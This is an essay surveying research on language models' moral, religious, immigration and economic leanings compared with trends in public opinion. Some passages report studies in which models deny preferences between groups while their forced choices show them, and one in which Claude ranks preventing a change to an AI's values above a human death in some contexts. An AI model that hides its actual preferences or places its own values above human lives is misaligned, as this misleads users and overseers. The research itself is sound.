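Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, asked several models 50 survey questions and told them to give their own considered position rather than predict the public's answer. One question, from Pew, was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In one published exchange, Inkling, a model with downloadable weights, chose "morally acceptable", while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra chose "not a moral issue", with the explanation that a sexual orientation doesn't harm or coerce anyone.

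Neither model condemned homosexuality, but a researcher who counted only "morally acceptable" as support would score them as opposites. Terra then changed its answer to "morally acceptable" after Inkling argued that the other option could sound evasive. Such switches were rare. Across all questions and model combinations, the chosen option was the same at the start and end of a debate in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

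Both models also completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The evidence on women's roles more broadly is less uniform. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) gave two blocks of the World Values Survey to four models in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini consistently rejected traditional gender roles, but DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model gave answers that seemed to contradict one another.

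In these results, most models are on the side that public opinion has been moving toward. The results don't show how far ahead of the public the models are, because log-odds can't be calculated from a single chosen option.

### Why American opinion on abortion barely moved

American attitudes to abortion and homosexuality were already changing at different rates before Gallup's moral series began. *Change, Continuity and Partisan Sorting on Moral Issues* (Ridenour, Schmitt and Norrander, 2019) reports that attitudes to abortion were mostly stable in the late twentieth century, while views on gay rights quickly became more liberal.

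One likely reason is that people who believe a fetus has the moral status of a child can oppose abortion by appealing to harm and equality, whereas opponents of homosexuality have to rely more on religion, purity or tradition. Personal contact probably matters too. Millions of Americans have learned that a friend or relative is gay, but many women who have had an abortion tell few people about it.

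In 1975, about a fifth of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that abortion should be legal under any circumstances. By 2023, roughly 60% of Democrats said so, compared with fewer than 10% of Republicans. The national figure rose only modestly, partly because the two parties' supporters moved in opposite directions.

Britain helps test these explanations. Support there for abortion when the woman does not want the child doubled in four decades, even though arguments about the fetus are just as available. The structure of the arguments therefore can't be the only explanation. Britain is also less religious than the United States, and its main parties have not made abortion a test of loyalty.

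### Do models lean equally on abortion and homosexuality?

If American opinion kept changing at its present rate for 25 years, 80% of Americans would find gay relations morally acceptable, but only 56% would say the same of abortion. A model that followed the American trend should give strongly liberal answers on homosexuality and nearly neutral ones on abortion.

The available answers don't fit that prediction well. In the survey's ethics block, Zhang and colleagues single out all four models as clearly more progressive than the world's public only on abortion. The block also covers homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage, but they don't single out those questions. They found three of the four models more favorable to euthanasia than the public.

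Triedman and Shmatikov found a similar pattern on medical aid in dying, which their nine models supported in 98.9% of forced choices. American opinion on this issue shows almost no long-run trend. Gallup found 68% support for legal doctor-assisted suicide in 2001 and 66% in 2024, with considerable movement in between. The models' near-unanimous support is therefore hard to explain as an extension of a trend in public opinion. A general preference for letting people decide about their own bodies would explain it better, as would the influence of secular, educated writers.

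*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports an exception in PaLM, an older Google model that favored "not justifiable" over "justifiable" when asked about abortion. The models Zhang and colleagues tested are also no longer current, and they were compared with the world's population rather than with Americans. The evidence suggests that models lean at least as strongly on abortion as on subjects where opinion has changed much faster, but it isn't strong enough to measure the difference. Researchers could measure it by asking current models both questions many times and comparing the answers with those of a single country's public.

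### Adultery as a check on general permissiveness

Adultery is the exception to the permissive trend, since acceptance of it has not grown worldwide. About one in ten Americans finds adultery morally acceptable, about the same share as at the start of the century. A model that followed these trends would therefore accept gay relationships and divorce but condemn adultery.

Some early models looked permissive about almost everything. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models, including two versions of GPT-2, on how people in 55 countries view 19 behaviors, such as divorce, bribery and tax evasion. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable), the survey responses averaged −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from +0.10 to +0.47. The models' scores came from the probabilities of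 phrases such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", so part of the difference may come from how common those phrases are in ordinary text.

That failure is probably weak evidence about current models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched national differences in moral judgments much better than most earlier models. Both tests also concern what models say about other people's views, not the models' own stance.

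Little direct evidence shows how current models judge adultery, partly because the latest World Values Survey has no question about it. One indirect clue is GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning about homosexuality, which held same-sex and heterosexual relationships to the same standards, including consent, honesty and care. An affair usually involves deceiving a spouse, so a model that applied those standards consistently would condemn most affairs.

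Such an answer would be some evidence for the trend explanation. American graduates have tended to be slightly more tolerant of affairs than other Americans, so a model that merely exaggerated graduates' views would be more tolerant too. But a model could give the same answer by following a simple rule against deception, without having learned anything about the direction of opinion. Pew's international surveys include questions about affairs, so this test would be easy to run.

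### Transgender questions

Transgender issues have no long-run trend to compare with models' answers. Few surveys asked about them before the 2010s, and on several questions opinion has since moved in the conservative direction:

- In Britain, support for letting transgender people change the sex on their birth certificate fell from 58% in 2016 to 30% in 2022. Some of this drop could come from the survey's change of method.
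- Pew found that the share of Americans who favor requiring transgender athletes to compete on teams that match their sex at birth rose from 58% in 2022 to 66% in 2025.
- Over the same three years, support for laws protecting transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public spaces fell from 64% to 56%.
- Gallup found that 46% of Americans considered changing one's gender morally acceptable in 2021 and 40% did in 2025.

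The third result shows that most Americans still favor equal treatment of transgender people in jobs and housing, although fewer do than before. A person can support this and also want separate rules for sport, so researchers who compare models with the public should not treat "transgender rights" as one issue.

Models seem to make a similar distinction. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports asking GPT-4o mini whether it was appropriate to attribute good traits to cisgender people (those who aren't transgender) and bad traits to transgender people. The model said no, and that people should be judged on their own actions and character. The question is very leading, so the answer can show only that the model rejects open prejudice.

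Models were more conservative on one disputed policy than their general lean would suggest. In a PoliticsBench role-play scenario about teaching gender theory to elementary school students, none of the eight models supported the teaching. Khetan and Khetan classified six as opposed, Grok as strongly opposed and GPT as "mixed / oppose". The public is divided on a related question. Pew found that the share of Americans who would make it illegal for public schools to teach about gender identity in elementary school rose from 41% in 2022 to 47% in 2025.

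This result counts against the idea that models repeat every position associated with progressive activists. But it comes from only one scenario, and "gender theory" may suggest something more abstract and less suitable for children than a lesson about respecting transgender classmates. Khetan and Khetan caution that a model playing a role can express the character's values instead of its own, and they report that GPT and Grok sometimes adopted religious personalities. Still, the models' answers across the scenarios generally leaned left, which makes it harder to dismiss a case where all eight leaned the other way.

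A defender of model values can't yet claim that history supports either side of these disputes. The ten-year fall in support might be a temporary reaction, like the one against gay rights in the 1980s, or it might last. If models took a strongly progressive line on birth certificates or sport, no established trend would support that part of their skew.

### Secularity and liberalism

Huemer's definition of liberalism contains no claim about whether God exists. Quakers and evangelical Christians led much of the campaign against slavery, and Martin Luther King was a Baptist minister. The Soviet Union, on the other hand, was officially atheist and persecuted believers.

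The Inglehart–Welzel map also measures the two separately, with secular values on one axis and self-expression on the other. China, for example, is highly secular but scores much lower on self-expression than the English-speaking countries. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Claude and GPT-5.5 placed countries too far toward self-expression but also slightly too far toward tradition. These were errors in describing other people, but they show that a liberal tilt need not come with a secular one.

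Religious people are more likely to oppose homosexuality and abortion, so the decline of religion may have caused part of the liberal trend on those subjects, but that doesn't make disbelief a liberal value.

### The record of religious decline

Religion has declined a great deal in many rich countries. In the census of England and Wales, the share of people describing themselves as Christian fell from 59% in 2011 to 46% in 2021. Pew's Religious Landscape Study found that 78% of American adults were Christian in 2007 and 62% in 2023–24.

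The American decline has since slowed or stopped. The Christian share has stayed between 60% and 64% since 2019, and Pew reported in December 2025 that the main measures of American religiousness had held steady since about 2020. It found no clear evidence of a religious revival among young adults. In the 2023–24 study, 80% of the oldest Americans identified as Christian, compared with 46% of those aged 18 to 24. Unless young people become more religious as they age, the national share will fall again as older generations die.

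Worldwide, by contrast, Pew estimates that the share of people with no religion rose only from 23.3% in 2010 to 24.2% in 2020. This is about +0.05 log-odds per decade, less than a tenth of the rate for acceptance of homosexuality. Many people left Christianity during those years, but religious populations are generally younger and have more children. The Muslim share grew by 1.8 percentage points. Affiliation is a crude measure, because people may keep a religious label while their beliefs weaken. Even so, it is hard to describe a secular model as ahead of humanity as a whole.

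### How models treat religious belief

Current models express much more doubt about religious claims than about scientific ones. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how confident they were in beliefs that participants in an earlier study had reported. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models averaged between 2.10 and 3.38 for religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for scientific ones. The human averages were 5.39 and 5.93.

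The comparison overstates the gap with the public, because the people were rating beliefs they already held. A fair test would include people who don't hold them. The difference between the models' own ratings of religion and science is still large, but it almost disappears when a model receives a participant's profile and answers as that person. Religious ratings then rise to between 5.08 and 5.49. Models can therefore represent religious people's confidence quite well, even though their own ratings show much less of it.

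Models with low confidence in religious claims don't necessarily distrust spiritual sources in general. Guan also showed models obscure New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People found the physicist more credible, but most models rated the spiritual leader higher. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, leaving them just as meaningless, the models rated the physicist higher. The models appear to treat religion as a separate subject with its own experts rather than judge every claim by scientific authority.

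Part of the doubt may be a side effect of safety training. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave General Social Survey questions to three small open models and scored the answers from −1 (no) to +1 (yes). On whether there is life after death, the models averaged −0.73 and Americans +0.61. On belief in God, the models averaged +0.03 and Americans +0.58.

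The researchers then removed the internal signal that makes these models refuse harmful requests, and the average rose to −0.07 for life after death and +0.33 for God. They suggest that training models to deny being conscious also makes them less willing to attribute minds to animals, objects and spirits. Scores rose on nearly everything, so some of the change may just be a greater readiness to agree. The effect on belief in God was much smaller in another of their experiments, where the average rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale. But if their explanation is even partly right, some of the models' secularity comes from a decision about how chatbots should describe themselves, unrelated to moral history.

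Models also seldom bring up religion when users ask for advice. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 150 questions that did not mention religion, on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. A judge model gave full credit to any answer that referred to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and about 8% of answers earned it. For one question, from a person who had made many mistakes in the past year, 63% of ratings from an American survey panel allowed for some religious content in an answer, but models included it 4% of the time.

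These figures exaggerate the typical gap because the researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. They also asked the panel about a conversation between two ordinary people, who might know each other's faith, rather than a chatbot advising a stranger. Wingate and colleagues don't interpret the results as anti-religious bias. Leaving out prayer isn't necessarily disrespectful to people who pray, although a religious user may reasonably find the advice incomplete.

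*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about converting between religions, using 14 religious categories. Every model favored some religions over others, and the favorites varied by model.

### Can secularity borrow support from the liberal trend?

Huemer claims that many societies converged on liberal values because those values are true. A defender of liberal models can't use this claim to justify secular ones just by arguing that religious belief has weakened as moral views have improved. The defender would need evidence that societies have similarly converged on disbelief, which the global figures don't provide, and would also need to show that the falsity of religious claims explains their decline better than urban life, schooling or economic security does.

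The liberal trend can support some positions *about* religion. Many societies have stopped punishing heresy, blasphemy and conversion, and these reforms follow directly from opposition to coercion and respect for individual dignity. That history can support a model's defense of a Muslim's right to become a Christian, or a Christian's right to become a Muslim. The same principles require treating both conversions alike, so the religious favoritism that researchers found goes against the liberal trend. A model's claim that life after death is unlikely may be correct, but defending it requires arguments about death rather than about moral progress.

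## Immigration and the equal worth of people across nations

Immigration is the most useful issue in the survey record for testing whether a model's values follow the trend in public opinion. Arguments from fairness strongly favor giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, and graduates are usually more favorable to immigration than other people, but public support for equal rights has fallen in the countries with data. A model that followed this trend would lean against equal rights, while one that followed either the principle of equality or the opinions of graduates would lean toward them.

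### Why support for immigrants' rights fell

Strimling and colleagues score each position by its argument advantage, or how much better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support it than the opposite position. Equal rights for immigrants scored 0.47, slightly above acceptance of divorce (0.44) and not far below acceptance of homosexuality (0.57). Their theory that opinion follows such arguments therefore predicted that support for equal rights for immigrants would rise about as fast as acceptance of divorce.

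They suggest that the theory failed because it doesn't account for changing circumstances. International migration grew over the period, and people may have become more worried about its social and economic consequences, which ratings of moral arguments don't capture. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

European opinion doesn't fit the simplest version of that explanation. MIT News' *Public opinion study in Europe shows drop in anti-immigration sentiment* describes a study in which political scientists Devin Caughey, Tom O'Grady and Christopher Warshaw combined about 2.7 million survey responses from 27 countries between 1981 and 2016. Europeans gave more favorable answers on immigration at the end of the period than a generation earlier, although many of their countries had taken in large numbers of migrants. Caughey thinks this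 may be because younger people have replaced older ones. He also says that when anti-immigration parties arise, some of their opponents become more fervently pro-immigrant.

The two findings can both be true. The survey question behind the decline covers only whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens, and a person can welcome newcomers while thinking citizenship should carry privileges. That question is closer to the principle of equality, but fewer surveys included it, and the stricter estimate of the decline is compatible with no change.

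American opinion on immigration has moved in both directions. Gallup's *Immigration* (2007), a page of trends that the company still updates, reports answers to two long-running questions. When Gallup asked whether the country should have more immigration, less or the same amount, the share wanting less was 33% in 1965, 65% in 1995, 28% in 2020, 55% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. When it asked whether immigration is a good or a bad thing for the country, the share answering "a good thing" rose from 64% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. That one-year rise of 0.75 log-odds is more than acceptance of homosexuality gains worldwide in a decade.

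The figure then fell to 73% in 2026, according to KFBK News Radio's *Support For Immigration Slips But Still Relatively High* (2026). Republicans and independents became less positive about immigration, while Democrats' support stayed high. The share of Americans who wanted stricter immigration measures also fell that year.

Political scientists often compare this kind of opinion to a thermostat. People want less immigration when the border seems out of control, and they object when enforcement becomes harsh. The comparison fits the recent swings fairly well, since crossings from Mexico reached a record in late 2023 and had fallen steeply by 2025, when the Trump administration began its deportation campaign. But opinion ended the sixty-year series about where it started, so there is no long-run direction for a model to follow.

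### What models and graduates favor

The open models that Ceron and colleagues tested mostly opposed restrictive migration policy. The exception was Pythia-12B, an older base model that slightly favored restriction. The models also favored an open foreign policy, which is the closest of the eight policy areas to the question of what a country owes foreigners.

The test did not include the leading commercial chatbots, so it gives only indirect evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would answer questions about visa numbers or deportation. It is also unsafe to infer a model's position on border enforcement from its position on migration, because the tested models had almost no consistent position on law and order.

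Graduates, like most of these models, tend to be more favorable to immigration. In 2007, the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Michael Hiscox analyzed surveys from 22 European countries and found that people with more education were more favorable to both skilled and unskilled immigration. In the United States, models tend to agree with Democrats, whose support for immigration held up in 2026 while other Americans' support fell.

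The trend is therefore the weakest explanation of the models' position. The multi-country series on equal rights moves away from that position, the European series moves toward it, and the American series has no settled direction. The principle of treating people equally and the class sympathies common among educated progressives both predict the position correctly. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where the two conflict.

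*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) gives an early example of models departing from their stated principles. It had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between applicants for immigration. Both models stated that gender should not influence such decisions, but with other conditions the same, GPT-3.5 was 16.8% less likely to choose men than women, and GPT-4 was 25.5% less likely. They also judged applicants by country of origin, for instance by crediting Poles with belonging to a skilled workforce. Much newer models have replaced both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that asking a model whether it supports equality is not enough to establish whether it treats people equally.

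### How forced choices become exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer how models weigh lives without asking them directly. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people in one country from a terminal illness or saving a different number in another country. The model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders because a model with no preference may always answer "A". Averaging over the two orders turns those answers into an even split.

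They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce the choices. In their model, each outcome has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next in a bell curve, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means give a probability of 50%. If the means differ by one unit of the combined spread in the denominator, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

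The last step was to fit a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives saved. The logarithm means that each doubling of the number adds the same amount of utility. Setting the utilities for two countries equal gives an exchange rate. If both countries have the same slope *a*, one life in country *Y* is worth exp((*b_Y* − *b_X*) / *a*) lives in country *X*.

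By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

The formula divides by *a*, which is small when a model's choices depend only weakly on how many people survive. A modest difference between countries can then produce a very large exchange rate. If *a* were twice as large and the gap between countries stayed the same, a rate of ten to one would fall to about three to one. The ratios therefore reflect how weakly the model responds to the number of survivors as well as how differently it treats nationalities.

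### Race, sex and immigration status

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, interpreted the GPT-4o results as showing that the model valued Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones. The writer then repeated the experiment on newer models, using categories for race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white lives at one-eighth of black lives and one-eighteenth of South Asian lives. GPT-5 valued the other races almost equally and white people at one-twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave results much like GPT-5's. Most of the models also favored women over men, by about 1.5 to one for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 to one for GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to equality on both race and sex.

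The results for immigration status are the hardest to take literally. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans, but ranked "illegal aliens" above only Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents. The two phrases describe the same people, so at least some of these numbers must measure the sympathy or hostility attached to a phrase rather than the worth the model assigns to a person. DeepSeek V3.1 ranked native-born Americans above every immigrant group, so newer models do not all favor immigrants.

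The preference for women has more support from other methods, though it is usually much smaller in those tests. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found that seven models favored women in 52% to 55% of choices in everyday value dilemmas, which did not involve trading lives. In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), people around the world also somewhat preferred to spare women when deciding whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Models may therefore have learned this preference from ordinary human opinion, without any influence from progressive politics.

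### How much depends on the wording

A model's ranking of nationalities may disappear if the model can decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o every pair of the countries used in the original analysis. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" for 100% of the pairs. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, a ranking reappeared.

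This shows that GPT-4o doesn't openly endorse unequal worth. It is weaker evidence that the model has no bias, because a biased person would probably choose the neutral answer too. An indifferent model should also have produced an even split in the original experiment once Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders.

A more damaging objection is that the original question was ambiguous. It asked which state of the world the model preferred, without saying that choosing one group meant death for the other, so a model could reasonably read the options as two pieces of news. Hearing that a man in Ohio had been cured of cholera, for example, might alarm you more than it pleased you, because it would mean there was cholera in Ohio.

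An independent critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with options that stated who would be saved and who would die. The rankings held, but most of the inequality disappeared. The rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The original study's first author replied that letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to one to one.

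*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences stay the same when a model is doing a task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned briefly and then chose between outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across outcomes ranging from money to nuclear war, the highest exchange rate for a typical pair was 2.47 times the lowest, depending on the context. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

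Some of the shifts between contexts were strange. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing the death of one person from a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Claude ranked the outcomes involving human life almost identically in every context, with correlations of at least 0.96, whereas Qwen's correlation fell as low as 0.42. This doesn't prove that Claude has a fixed ranking of regions, because the outcomes included both saving a life and adding a year to one, and a consistent preference for saving lives would raise the correlation by itself.

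Models don't favor poorer countries on every subject. Trhlik and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which GPT-4o mini generally rated places in the rich Global North higher. In their own tests of subjective questions, such as which country has cooler people or better "vibes", Claude, Qwen and Mistral leaned toward the Global South. All five models moved toward the South when writing a video script and toward the North when given no task.

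These results suggest that some models do favor certain groups over others when they must choose quickly, but that the ratios of ten or twenty to one come largely from the method. The ratios are therefore not a reliable measure of the value a model places on a life.

### Unequal weights and the liberal principle

Even a rate of 1.7 to one, if it reflected a stable preference, would depart from the moral equality of persons, the central commitment of liberalism in Huemer's sense. This would be true even if the rate favored groups that progressives want to help. The liberal objection to racial hierarchy was that race has no bearing on how much a person's life matters, and that objection applies whichever race is favored.

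Giving priority to disadvantaged people is a serious argument for sending doctors or aid to poor countries, where unmet needs are greater and the same money often saves more lives. It is a much less convincing defense here, because the question already fixes how many people survive in each option. Need also can't explain why GPT-4o valued Japanese lives above American ones, since Japan is a rich country. And it isn't obvious why atheists would need more help than Christians, many of whom live in poor countries.

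Unequal weights would also conflict with the direction of moral history. Attitudes in the United States have moved strongly against ranking people by race, as the near-universal approval of interracial marriage shows, so a model that discounted white lives would go against both that trend and the principle of equal worth. Few graduates would endorse an exchange rate of eight to one if they saw it. The most natural explanation is that models learned warmer and colder associations with particular groups from their training text, and that these associations show up when a model is forced to choose without reasoning first.

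However, models shouldn't be judged by the public's own behavior. Many people put their compatriots first, so a model that weighed everyone equally would differ from them, and a defender could count that difference in liberalism's favor. But the defender can't excuse partiality in the opposite direction.

### Whether forced trade-offs predict behavior

In these experiments, a model only prints a letter, and its answer doesn't affect anyone's life. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the inferred utilities predict answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This links the forced choices to what models say in their own words, but the open-ended questions, like the ones about illnesses, were hypothetical.

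Arctotherium worries that American military analysts could consult a model without knowing its preferences and, as a result, put Pakistani lives ahead of American ones. Their requests would normally include objectives, rules and many details, any of which could outweigh a slight preference between nationalities. The experiments include no example of a model making such a trade in real work.

Smaller biases do appear in tasks that resemble real decisions. In David Rozado's 2025 study of hiring decisions, all the major models recommended female candidates more often than male ones. Hiring managers use language models to sort applicants, so a modest bias there could affect more people than a very large exchange rate in a questionnaire. A comparable test of equal worth across nations would give current models a realistic task, such as dividing an aid budget or ordering a waiting list for treatment.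 Researchers would let the models reason, change only the nationality, race or sex of the people involved, and count how often the decision changed.

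## Economic policy

Language models tend to lean left on economic policy, though usually less than on social questions. Someone defending the social lean can point to half a century of changing attitudes to homosexuality, divorce and women's roles. The economic lean is much harder to defend this way, because opinion on taxes, spending and regulation has mostly gone back and forth.

### Economic opinion in Europe

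The fullest record comes from Caughey, O'Grady and Warshaw's *Policy Ideology in European Mass Publics, 1981–2016* (2019), the source of the immigration trend described earlier. Few of its 109 questions appeared in all 27 countries and in every year, so the study could not simply average the answers. It used item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different tests. This method treats a group's conservatism as a hidden quantity that makes conservative answers more likely, and estimates how strongly each question reflects that quantity.

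The result was four separate scales, one for social issues, one for immigration and two for economics. The economic scales separate two kinds of question:

- *Absolute* questions are about principles, such as whether the government should be responsible for reducing income differences.
- *Relative* questions are about changes from current policy, such as whether taxes on the rich are too high or whether the government should spend more on the unemployed.

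People with the same principles can answer relative questions differently if their governments have different policies. Norwegians are well to the left on whether the state should provide for the unemployed, but to the right on whether it should spend more on them, probably because it already spends a lot. Answers can also change over time even if principles don't. A voter who thinks the state should spend 25% of national income on welfare will ask for more when it spends 22% and for less when it spends 28%.

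Social conservatism fell steadily over the 36 years. On absolute economic questions, Europeans became considerably more conservative in the 1980s and then changed little until the financial crisis of 2008–09. They moved sharply left during and just after the crisis but had returned to their earlier position by 2016, ending the period somewhat further right on economic principles than they began it.

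On relative questions, opinion has moved left since the mid-1990s. Caughey and colleagues suggest that people wanted more spending because governments were cutting back their welfare states. They also found that when a country's public moved right on these questions, its unemployment benefits tended to become less generous. If governments follow opinion and the public then reacts against the resulting policies, answers to relative questions can swing back and forth for decades without any lasting change. Absolute questions are the better test of whether moral views have changed, and answers to them show no leftward trend.

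The study also found that countries with more liberal views on sex and gender were neither more nor less left-wing on economic principles, which is a reason not to assume that social and economic liberalism go together. On relative questions, the socially liberal countries of northern Europe were generally further right than the more conservative south and east. A model that combines liberal social views with left-wing economic ones resembles a familiar kind of progressive voter, but that combination doesn't reflect how societies generally develop.

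A trend that has only just begun among the young can be hard to see in national averages. O'Grady (2022), in *Is ideological polarisation by age group growing in Europe?*, looked for one by extending the series to 2018 and dividing people into six age groups. Young Europeans were more socially liberal than their elders but also more opposed to taxes and government spending. This combination held in 20 of the 27 countries, and only Denmark showed any sign that the young wanted higher taxes and spending than the old.

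The gap between young and old on economic policy opened in the late 1990s and is fairly modest. Majorities of both groups favor higher spending on pensions, for instance, and on absolute questions the age groups now hardly differ. The data end before the pandemic and the inflation that followed it. Still, social attitudes have become more liberal partly because younger generations have replaced older ones, and O'Grady's results give no reason to expect the same of economic attitudes.

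### Economic opinion in the United States

American opinion on redistribution has been even steadier. The General Social Survey's *eqwlth* question asks people to choose a number from 1 (the government ought to reduce income differences between rich and poor) to 7 (it should not concern itself with them). According to Fox Business' *How the General Social Survey asks about income inequality*, the answers varied little over the question's first 36 years. Most Americans think upper-income people pay too little tax, but in Gallup's polls that share has fallen from 77% in 1992 to about six in ten in recent years.

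Newer polls show a possible move to the left. In November 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 53% of Americans preferred a bigger government providing more services and 46% a smaller one providing fewer. The share wanting more government help for people in need was 45%, up from 40% in 2019. The rate of change in support for a bigger government depends heavily on the starting point. It is about 0.2 log-odds per decade measured from March 2019, when support was 50%, but about 1.2 measured from April 2024, when support was 48%.

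Two polls from 2025 differ on whether Americans' support for more government action is unusually high. Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* reports that 40% of Americans wanted the government to do more to solve the country's problems, while 51% said it was doing too much. Both figures are close to their long-term averages. SSRS, a polling company, offered the same two statements in a survey for CNN, and The Spokesman-Review reports that 58% wanted the government to do more, the highest figure in 33 years. Part of the difference arises because about 9% of Gallup's respondents chose neither statement, compared with 1% of CNN's. The polls' different methods probably explain much of the rest.

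The political scientist James Stimson developed an index called *policy mood* to summarize many such series. He explained in Mother Jones' *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019) that the method compares each question only with the same question asked at other dates. If support for more health spending rises from 40% to 44%, for example, that counts as a liberal movement whatever the level of support for other programmes. The index then combines the movements from many questions.

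Mood behaves much like the relative scale in Europe. According to the political science site Good Authority, Americans generally become more conservative under Democratic presidents and more liberal under Republican ones, and the two most conservative years between 1952 and 2024 were 1952 and 1980. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) reports that 2018 was the most liberal year up to that point, but only slightly more liberal than 1961. Opinion moved toward bigger government in 2025, when a Republican was president again, which fits the same pattern, so it is too early to call the move a trend.

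Public opinion on regulation depends heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Government's scope, efficiency and role in regulating business* shows that 58% of Americans agreed in 2024 that government regulation of business is necessary to protect the public good. But when Pew asked in November 2025 what regulation does in practice, only 24% said it does more good than harm, while 30% said it does more harm than good and 44% said about the same amount of each. Many people evidently accept the principle but dislike the results. A researcher could therefore find the same model to the left or the right of the public, depending on which question they used.

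### The longer record

The case for a leftward trend is stronger over a century and a half. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883 and public pensions in 1889. Around 1900, even the richest countries typically spent no more than 1% or 2% of national income on welfare. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now spend about a fifth on average. Conservative governments have trimmed these programmes, but hardly any have tried to abolish them. This is evidence about laws and budgets rather than attitudes, and ageing populations explain part of the growth. Still, the idea that the state should support people who are too old or ill to work has spread about as widely as votes for women.

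Central planning spread for decades and was then mostly abandoned. Around 1980, roughly a third of the world's people lived under communist governments, most of which owned the factories and decided what they would make. China began to allow markets in 1978, the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and North Korea is now one of the few countries that still try to plan most of their economies. In 1950, many intelligent people believed that history was moving toward socialism, and they had several decades of evidence. If they had built language models with a socialist lean, they could have defended it by saying that history was moving that way, as defenders of liberal models do today.

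Trade policy has changed direction several times. Britain ended its main tariffs on grain in the 1840s, but most industrial countries raised tariffs later in the century and again in the 1930s. They lowered them for decades after the Second World War, until the United States raised its own steeply in 2025. Public opinion doesn't necessarily follow policy. In early 2025, as the US government was turning against foreign trade, the share of Americans who told Gallup that it is mainly an opportunity for growth reached 81%.

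With series like these, a defender and a critic can each choose a starting date that suits them.

| Measure | From one starting date | From another |
|---|---|---|
| Top US federal income tax rate (now 37%) | Up from 7% in 1913 | Down from 94% in 1945 |
| European views on economic principles (to 2016) | Further right than in 1981 | About the same as before the 2008 crisis |
| US policy mood (to 2018) | Much more liberal than in 1980 | Almost the same as in 1961 |
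| Americans who see trade as an opportunity (81% in 2025) | Up from 41% in 2008 | Almost the same as in 2020 (79%) |

Over short periods, the trend in acceptance of homosexuality also depends on the starting date, as the recent American decline shows. But over any period of thirty years or more since the 1980s, acceptance has risen in most Western countries, while the economic series show no such consistent trend over periods of that length.

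### Measured positions of models

Ceron and colleagues found that open models generally favor more social welfare. Evidence suggests that commercial models lean the same way, but only mildly. *Measuring Argument Salience* looks at which arguments eight models raise on contested topics, which they put first and how fully they develop each one.

All eight models scored as socially libertarian and economically left of centre by each of these measures, but the economic lean was often small. According to *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened with a left-wing argument in 59% of its responses on economic subjects and Grok 4 in 52%.

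*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with real political parties. In the Netherlands, models scored between about 4 and 6 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), alongside the centre-left and social-liberal parties. In Norway, they were closer to the core of the progressive bloc. Calling a model "left of centre" means little without naming the country, because a position that counts as moderate in one parliament can be clearly left-wing in another.

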